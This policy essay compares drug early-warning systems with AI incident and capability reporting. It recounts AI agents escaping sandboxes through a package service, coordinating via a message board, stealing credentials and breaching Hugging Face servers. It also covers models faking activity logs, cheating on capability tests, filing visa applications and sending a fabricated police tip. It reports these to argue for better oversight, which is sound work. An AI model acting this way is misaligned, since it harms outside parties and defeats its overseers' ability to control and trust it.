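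EUDA's *Perspectives on drugs* compares how European countries define the substances they control. Generic definitions, as in Ireland and the United Kingdom, cover a precisely described family, such as every compound formed by certain changes to a parent molecule. Analogue definitions, as in Latvia and Bulgaria, refer more loosely to similar structure and effects. Norway removed the word "derivatives" from its rules in 2013 because it had proved unclear in prosecutions. The British Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 covers any substance, whatever its chemistry, that "affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state", if somebody intends people to take it for that purpose. This is close to a ban on a capability, because it defines the hazard by what the substance does and leaves the list of substances open.

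What counts as the same drug is partly a legal convention, which weakens the contrast with AI but does not remove it. In a dispute over an analogue, both sides normally agree on which molecule is in the packet and argue about how to classify it, whereas METR could not settle how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was.

### The cost of a vague definition

Many of the experts interviewed for the coordinated disclosure proposal independently complained that existing definitions of dual-use or dangerous capabilities were too vague, one of the clearest points of agreement in the interviews. The proposal nevertheless took its working definition from the 2023 executive order, which did not specify what level of performance or risk would qualify.

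The designers predicted that vagueness would cause both over-reporting and under-reporting. Companies afraid of liability for staying silent would report anything that might qualify, so the office would struggle to find the important cases. Companies would also withhold some reports for fear that these fell outside any legal protection that came with reporting. The two effects would not cancel out, because the extra reports would mostly be harmless, while the missing ones could be serious. These were predictions about a system that did not exist, but both incentives are plausible.

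The EU's "may pose" test for new drugs is also vague, but it works because only the harm is uncertain. Even if a country reports a compound that turns out to be harmless, the network knows exactly which compound it found, and others can add to the file or drop the matter. A report of a "dangerous cyber capability" leaves unclear both what the capability is and how dangerous it is.

The designers wanted a better definition to list more dangerous abilities, including social engineering and acting autonomously, and to set the level at which each becomes serious. They also suggested that some reports should cover a model's propensities, which are what it tends to do rather than what it can do. The GPT-5.6 Sol results support this, since the model's tendency to cheat was the main reason METR could not measure its ability.

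### Three possible units

In AI monitoring, the simplest counterpart to a compound is a model. A model has a known developer and usually a name, and anyone who has its parameters can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any parameter changes. By comparing these codes, two observers could be more certain that they have the same model than most chemists are about what is in a powder.

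But a model can do more after its release than testers found before it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games had risen from 13.3% to 38.3% without retraining, after staff changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and summarised old moves instead of losing them. OpenAI's own products already used both settings, so in this case the change mostly corrected the measurement. An outside programmer could produce a real gain by building better tools for a model, and the fingerprint would not change. The drug system handles a similar problem by monitoring a substance after notification for changes in a known hazard. An AI register would need to do the same for models, with a rule about which new tools or results justify another look.

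The fingerprint can also be too strict, because changing a single parameter of an open-weight model produces a different file with practically the same abilities. Commercial names are too broad, because one name may cover several models. On a test of professional work in November 2026, the leaderboard scored Claude Fable 5.2 on 113 of 122 tasks and excluded the other nine because they used a fallback model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

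A capability threshold avoids these difficulties because it identifies a hazard rather than a particular model. Many models can reach the same threshold, just as many packets can contain the same drug. A threshold can also distinguish between models that are sold together. In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol had not, according to its published safety assessment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

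A threshold works well until measurements fall on both sides of it. Suppose the threshold were a time horizon of 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall short if cheating counted as failure, though the confidence interval for that estimate extends to 40 hours, and would far exceed the threshold if cheating counted as success. Someone would have to make a judgement, as METR did when it concluded from other evidence that the model had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement.

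A result below a capability threshold is weaker evidence than one above it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a public testing body, spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. AISI nevertheless stressed that its results showed the minimum the models could do, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). A success proves that a model can do the task under those conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better elicitation, or might have behaved differently because it was being tested. Thresholds also differ between companies, so two reports of a "high" capability may not describe the same level.

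AISI had tested the models without the safeguards against cyberattacks that the public versions have. This suggests a third unit, the model together with its safeguards and form of access, which comes closest to what a member of the public can do. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes the main controls: filters on what users ask and what the model produces, and restrictions on who may use it. The paper also points out that misuse often needs more than AI. A model that designs a new poison is a danger only if somebody can make and distribute the poison, whereas a drug acts on whoever takes it.

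This unit doesn't work for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Theft of a model's parameters would have much the same result. A register of public products would also miss models that only their developers use, and incidents during testing such as the Hugging Face break-in. And developers adjust their safeguards often, so if every change made a new unit, the register would fill with entries that differed only in one filter.

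No single unit can replace the compound, but a notification can combine the model, the capability threshold it has reached, and its safeguards and access. The threshold would indicate the hazard, and the safeguards and access would show who is exposed to it. The notification would also have to include the test conditions, just as one for a new drug includes analytical data. An entry might record that OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to have reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement in November 2026, with stated tools and elicitation, and had released it to the public with certain safeguards. Officials could then count the models that had reached a given threshold on a given test, but they would have to start a new count whenever the test changed, which drug agencies rarely need to do.

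## Incident databases as detectors

Laboratories and hospitals that have no part in making new drugs are usually the first to find them. The closest AI equivalent is a small group of public databases that collect reports of harm, but the people and software that compile them work mostly from the news and do not examine AI systems.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities, the environment or legal rights, including labour and intellectual property rights. An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. The OECD's *Defining AI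 Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) also has draft definitions of a serious incident, a disaster and a serious hazard. It does not define a near miss, which would normally count as a hazard because harm was possible but did not occur.

The OECD would therefore class an AI agent that escapes its test environment and does no damage as a hazard at most, even though the agent acted outside its authorised limits. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, might well list the same event as an incident, because its definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, as quoted in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The database also has a category called "issues" for harms that nobody has yet observed, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025).

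An incident may reveal nothing new about what AI systems can do. Of five entries on the front page of the AI Incident Database in September 2026, two concerned police officers who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a wife or girlfriend. Another concerned transcription software that wrongly recorded drug use in a patient's medical notes. The officers misused an established tool, and the transcription software failed at its task.

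Even when an AI system causes harm by doing something difficult, such as breaking into a network, the incident shows only that it succeeded once. A capability claim also needs a success rate and details of the tools and elicitation used. Databases built from news reports rarely include these because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, they mostly hold high-level information. Outsiders cannot analyse the records that developers keep private.

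### How the two main collections work

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor's software retrieves the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day. An OpenAI language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

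The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the classification that most of its articles received. For example, if two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar events already in the monitor and decides whether to merge any of them. The OECD gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found per day, about 10 and 30. It does not independently verify what the articles say.

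The AI Incident Database relies on contributors to submit reports, mostly news articles they have come across, and on volunteer editors to review them and group them by incident. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Source | News articles | Submissions: mostly news, with some legal filings, academic articles and social media posts |
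| Who decides what to include | Language models | Human editors |
| Treatment of potential harm | Separate category (hazards) | Near harm counts as an incident |
| Size in spring 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,460 incidents |

The AI Incident Database had 869 incidents in January 2025, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), and by September 2026 its entry numbers had reached 1,697. This growth partly reflects the contributors' effort, including their work adding older incidents. One of the two entries about police officers, for example, cites a news report from October 2022. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also covers controversies, as well as algorithms and automation that may not be AI.

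Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. A chatbot's reply that shocks an American user and goes viral will probably pass all six. Harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country may not pass the second, because each applicant sees only their own rejection.

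The OECD's page *AI Incidents* describes the growth in recorded incidents as exponential, but acknowledges that the media and academic publications probably cover only a small subset of incidents. A rising total can mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them or that journalists have become more interested in them. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares 14 themes by their share of coverage, which removes the effect of overall growth. But a theme's share can fall while its incidents become more frequent, because newspapers have turned to other topics.

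### Records are not events

City Update, a Düsseldorf company that develops AI products for businesses, opened a register called ai-incidents.eu in October 2026. It began with 25,824 records from seven collections, including the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and a collection of AI hallucinations in court proceedings. The Austrian news outlet Heute cautioned that this total was not a count of distinct or independently confirmed incidents, because several records can describe the same event. The overlap could be large, since the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database draw on many of the same news stories.

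A single collection can also contain duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. One likely reason for the duplicates is that the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can appear as a new event.

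Conversely, one entry can cover many harms. For the same question, the AI Incident Database returned 12 entries for 2025, which a language model judged to contain between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm. Almost all of these came from two entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters across several platforms.

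Researchers need rules for merging records. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. They first joined records that shared a news article or a database number. They then had a language model compare similar records dated within 45 days of each other, and told it to keep them separate when in doubt, since a wrong merge would erase an incident. This left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed that spring, partly because they also dropped news events in which no harm occurred or AI played no part.

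Drug agencies can skip most of this work, because they match reports by chemical structure.

### From a knife attack to entry 1691

On 1 October 2024 a man stabbed and seriously injured three five-year-old boys in Zürich-Oerlikon. According to the indictment for attempted murder, he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. The Swiss news site 20 Minuten reported this shortly before the trial, and the AI Incident Database listed the case as incident 1691 on 16 September 2026, almost two years after the attack. This entry lacks four things that a notification of a new drug includes.

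A forensic chemist can retest a seized powder. The equivalent here would be the man's conversations with ChatGPT, but the database entry is based on a news report, so outsiders can't put the same questions to the model, or to a competing one, and compare the answers.

**Laboratory confirmation.** The database's editors check whether a report fits their definition but do not test the AI system, so the entry's title states only that ChatGPT "was reportedly used". A court may establish whether the man used it, but need not decide whether ChatGPT gave him anything a search engine would not have. That is the main question for early warning, because if the planner gained nothing from the model, the case is not evidence of a dangerous capability.

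Incident records often lack a stable identifier for the AI model involved. "ChatGPT" is the name of a product, and OpenAI changes the models behind it. By the time the database listed the attack, OpenAI had introduced GPT-5, so a test of the current ChatGPT would not show what the man had used. Of the 3,828 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues classed as malicious use, 1,706 are recorded without the name of any organisation that provided or deployed the AI system. An official could not tell from these records whether the same model was used in a series of frauds.

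EU countries must report new drugs, but nobody was required to report the Zürich case to the AI Incident Database. The prosecutors must have known about the link to ChatGPT before they wrote the indictment, but their job was to prepare a trial.

The wait was unusually long but not exceptional. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap between the start of the harm and the incident date in the databases was 117 days, and a quarter of the gaps exceeded 485 days. Companies seldom report incidents themselves. Of 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, the companies reported 33 in those filings. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors, so this is a narrow test of openness. Some newer laws require AI companies to report serious incidents to authorities.

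### Do incidents come too late?

A model has its capabilities by the end of training, if not earlier. An incident reveals one of them only after someone has gained access to the model and used it, harm has followed, and an observer has traced the harm to AI. A fair objection is that an incident database will therefore nearly always detect a capability later than a competent test would. The delay is most serious for capabilities whose first harmful use could be a catastrophe. For example, if a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, there may be no minor incident before a major one.

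The non-profit Future Society heard similar doubts at its Athens Roundtable in London in December 2025, where 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious AI incidents in a closed session. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises their ideas, which had notable support but not consensus. Participants thought that incidents were detected too late, mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. They also thought that for the gravest harms, even rapid detection and response might be inadequate, and that faster reporting would achieve little if regulators lacked the expertise to interpret the reports or the power to act on them.

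The participants also found existing definitions of an incident inconsistent, and identified three points of disagreement:

- Some definitions require proven harm, while others include near misses and hazards.
- Some are limited to accidents and malfunctions, while others include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as deepfakes used for fraud.
- Some cover only discrete events, while others include diffuse effects such as widespread job losses.

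A broad definition of "incident" catches early warning signs that a narrow one would miss, but it produces too many reports to sort through. The Future Society therefore recommends a broad definition with duties for companies that increase with severity, from voluntary reporting of near misses to compulsory reporting of severe incidents. EU drug law also sets a low threshold for reporting, but countries must report everything that meets it.

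Supporters of incident monitoring can reply that tests miss things too. Lawsuits over suicides describe conversations of thousands of messages, and models can respond worse as a conversation gets longer. A test of single questions would not show this decline. People who misuse AI also put more effort into some tasks than any tester does. In late 2025, for example, state-sponsored hackers began to use AI tools for autonomous espionage campaigns, which showed defenders some of what the models could do under real conditions.

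This reply is strongest on near misses, which can reveal an ability before anyone is hurt. But a news-based database is least likely to catch them. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had failed, there might have been no story for the OECD's software to find. The Future Society notes that dangerous behaviour often appears first in models that developers are using internally, where no outside body requires them to document it. The reply therefore supports better reporting by developers more than it supports the existing databases.

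### A counterpart to wastewater and hospital data

Drug agencies supplement voluntary reports with other sources of data. Chemists measure drug residues in a city's sewage to estimate how much its residents consume, and hospitals record poisonings as part of their ordinary work. The closest AI equivalent to sewage data is the record of what users ask and how models respond.

OpenAI published one such measurement in October 2025, reporting that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With around 850 million weekly users by December, this would be more than a million people a week. OpenAI also published results on how often its successive models gave a desirable response in challenging conversations of this kind.

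Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from these figures to all chatbots in the United States. They multiplied the 0.15% by the number of American users and applied OpenAI's response rates, assuming other companies' chatbots were similar.

| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
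| Share with such a response | 60% | About 33% |

The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, but the risk in each conversation fell by nearly half. A database that counts incidents could show only the rise. The totals are rough and may be too high, because OpenAI measured the responses in challenging conversations, not typical ones. Mengesha and colleagues ran simulations to allow for the uncertainty in their estimates. In 59% of them, use had grown but the risk per conversation had not, and in 10% both had grown. In the rest, the trend was too weak to classify.

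Like wastewater analysis, this method can track a known danger but is unlikely to discover a new one, because somebody must already know what to look for. It also depends on the developer, whereas a city can sample its own sewers. By May 2026 Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini. Open-weight models that people run on their own computers leave no central record. Mengesha and colleagues could not establish a trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose what they use and nobody reports the attacks that fail.

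Users' public posts are another source. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes a search of online posts for cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its users did not intend. Software groups posts about the same event, and the researchers then check every group of three or more posts by hand, because the software can confuse similar events, such as separate cases of Anthropic's Claude deleting a user's data. Posts can appear within hours and often come from the person affected, so they may be quicker than the news. But they reveal only behaviour that the user noticed, which is a serious gap when the behaviour is deception.

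A counterpart to hospital data would be cheaper to set up. The Future Society suggests adding standard codes for AI to the records that public health bodies already keep, so that a doctor who treats a patient after a chatbot's bad advice could mark the case. Police forces could do the same. The codes would miss cases in which nobody asked about AI, but the people entering them would see the harm directly and have no stake in the product.

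## Reports from the companies that build the models

Developers hold most of the evidence that incident databases lack: the logs of what a model did, its test results and the model itself. A second objection to the comparison with drugs is therefore that an early warning system for AI would depend on companies reporting on their own products, whereas police, customs laboratories and hospitals can find a new compound without its maker's help. A company can delay a report, leave things out or decide that nothing reportable has happened. There is precedent for this arrangement in medicine, where manufacturers also report on their own products.

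The same access makes much earlier warning possible. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Outsiders could not have bought or tested it. OpenAI was measuring the model's full capabilities, so it was running it without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. A drug monitoring agency could learn as much about a new drug only if it had someone in the illicit laboratory on the day the chemist first made it.

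But a developer can warn others only about what it has noticed, and two cases from 2026 suggest that noticing can take a long time.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted for them. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report traces the trouble to May, when agents in training runs began to use Artifactory in ways nobody had intended.

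On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online files that it could not open, so it tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

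On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service with extra protections and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

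The next day agents were back on the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers to their test. On 10 July one of them found the access credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset file that caused Hugging Face's servers to return their own credentials. By 13 July agents had run code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

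Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its internal systems. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. OpenAI realised that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and announced this on 21 July.

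OpenAI had warning signs seven weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure, but Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack and make it public. Each company held evidence that the other needed. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done to its servers but not who ran them. OpenAI had the agents' records but had not connected them with the attack.

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its first public account, however, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally and did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. An outsider who relied on that account would have thought the monitoring had worked better than it did.

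### The Medicare portal

In the other case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access on 18 June 2026 to files, some of them non-public, on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach in August, during a review of old records that it had started after the Hugging Face attack. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by writing to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

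OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the breach and another 10 to 40 days to report it, depending on the exact date of discovery in August. Discovery was slow partly because the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. The delay in reporting is harder to excuse, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged that the company should have been a lot faster.

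Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, so in this case the developer seems to have known first. But OpenAI knew about the breach only because it had searched its records after a different incident.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began to review its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. In around 141,000 evaluation runs, it found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside testing environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Government Technology reported that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed at the time.

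One of the models, Mythos 5, concluded that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes this account in a letter and complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

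After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found nothing else as severe, but a further search for less severe cases led to new disclosures on 9 October. In one case, a model that could not load a practice version of a government form found the real form and submitted it. The State Department counted 20 visa applications from Anthropic's models, all incomplete, and processed none of them. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter caught the tip. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content for its task and did not mean to mislead anyone.

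PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) gives dates for both. Those dates and the two OpenAI cases show how much the delays varied.

| Case | Event | Developer identified it | Developer told the affected party | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days from the first intrusion |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
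| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September | 84 days |
| First 19 visa applications | August 2025 | Late September 2026 | Early October 2026 | About 14 months |

The delay is shortest in the case where the victim had noticed the attack and said so publicly. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and companies will always seem slow when they go back through old records. Still, developers usually have the evidence first but may not look at it until someone outside gives them a reason to, so the assumption that they know first needs correcting.

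### What the law makes companies report

The EU and several American states have written reporting duties into law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies them to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets out the details. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses the subject.

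| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does it cover capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Indirectly: developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes a threshold of computing power |
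| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, with serious cybersecurity breaches named separately | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The AI Office | Yes: a report on the model's risks and test results, due by its release |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police | Partly: confidential summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use |
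| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident, defined largely as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | The state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | Partly: developers must publish how they manage severe risks |

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Under the law, theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* gives the threshold for such a risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.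 The breach did not qualify because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out. The outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for such evaluations does not apply. The state evidently did not read the law that way. A spokesperson said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

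California's legislators chose the high threshold for reporting. They amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* noted that New York's original bill would have required reports when there was only a potential for serious harm. The final law moved closer to California's. EU drug law sets a low bar for reporting and a high one for listing. California's test for reporting is similar to the EU's test for listing, so its officials may hear of a hazard only after it has hurt people.

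OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. The most likely reason is that the code has a separate category for cybersecurity breaches, which doesn't require anyone to be injured.

In the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the policy researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin point out that no US federal law or regulation requires AI companies to report incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines. Lee and Hedlin add that the lack of reporting requirements weakens the incident channel that the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the same month, since a government can only pass on what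 its companies have told it.

Another weakness of the California and New York deadlines is that they run from when the company discovers or confirms an incident. A 15-day limit would have shortened the Medicare delay by at most 25 days and would not have affected the weeks before August. Drug laboratories have no comparable reason to leave a powder unexamined, but a company under these rules could benefit from not searching its logs, because it doesn't have to report incidents it doesn't find.

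Capabilities get less attention than incidents. Under the EU code, companies should submit test results, but only by the time they release a model, and they may never release a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. California's summaries do cover internal use. The arrangement that deals most directly with capabilities is a private agreement between companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of its use unclear. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notification of the right people, but the agreement gives no government a right to be notified.

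### The changes of autumn 2026

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded quickly to Anthropic's October disclosures. On 9 October it announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. PJ Media noted that the statement included no penalty for companies that stayed silent, and Lee and Hedlin point out that the force is not a regulator. A few days later, the force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to report incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

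On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing advanced agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the cybersecurity agency. The practices introduce the term "SI control incident", in which SI stands for superintelligence, the administration's word for AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the definition has three main elements:

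- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed them.
- They compromise rules or controls, explicit or implicit, that the operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge.

A "control near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither definition requires harm to anyone outside the company, so both are far broader than California's. By these definitions, the agents' internet access on 26 May was probably a control incident, and the failed attempt on 8 May a near-miss. If OpenAI had reported both, officials would have had some notice by early June that its agents were trying to leave their sandbox and sometimes succeeding.

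The definition leaves out an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, because an adversary directed the agent. It also covers only what an agent has done, so a model that could help to design a virus but has never overstepped its task would not qualify.

The agencies ask companies to share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible. Both are voluntary, though The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that existing legal duties to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA still apply.

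On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert affected bodies in Singapore as soon as it was "confident" that an incident had occurred, but he did not commit to a deadline. He supported binding rules and thought that governments should set the time limits, because some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know at once. EU drug law provides for both, with an early notification based on chemistry and a later report on the harm. AI rules could similarly require a short first notice and a full account afterwards.

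Work on the guidance continued into November. NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response and may add a separate part on AI systems that cause harm without an attacker, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST also plans to study what information companies should share.

In December, TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticised the October practices for addressing only the organisations that train, test or deploy agents. Its author, a co-founder of a security company, counted about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half described incidents that reached an outside party. His own tally exceeds 80, but he does not explain how he counted, and he sells protection against such incidents.

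### GovAI's repairs

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations to the governments that already have reporting rules. Most of the recommendations correspond to something that went wrong in 2026, but some of the examples in this table are not GovAI's.

| Recommendation | What it might have changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | OpenAI would have had to report the failed escape attempt of 8 May |
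| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | California could have required a report on Hugging Face |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI could not have negotiated what investigators examined |
| Make it easier to identify whose agent did something | Hugging Face might have known on 16 July whom to call |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Reviews like the one that uncovered the Medicare breach would not depend on what a company happened to save |
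| Try out safe harbours, which give legal protection to those who report early and candidly | Companies would have had less to fear from disclosure |
| Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out and share the lessons | An outsider might have questioned the restart of 7 July, a day before agents escaped again |

The recommendation on training and internal use would probably have the most effect, because the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests. The recommendation on near misses is harder to apply. Around 1,200 agents used the message board before the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's scan flagged millions of transcripts for a closer look. A duty to report every attempt to cross a boundary could overwhelm a 15-person office like the one in the coordinated disclosure proposal. Regulators would need rules for grouping related events and deciding which attempts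 matter.

GovAI's seven points also cover only incidents, so they would not require a company to report that its new model is unexpectedly good at something dangerous.

### Reasons to stay silent, and some remedies

A useful incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that the same facts are valuable to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. For example, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general announced an investigation. If another company found a similar incident in its logs and no victim knew about it, the company might decide that it was safer to stay silent.

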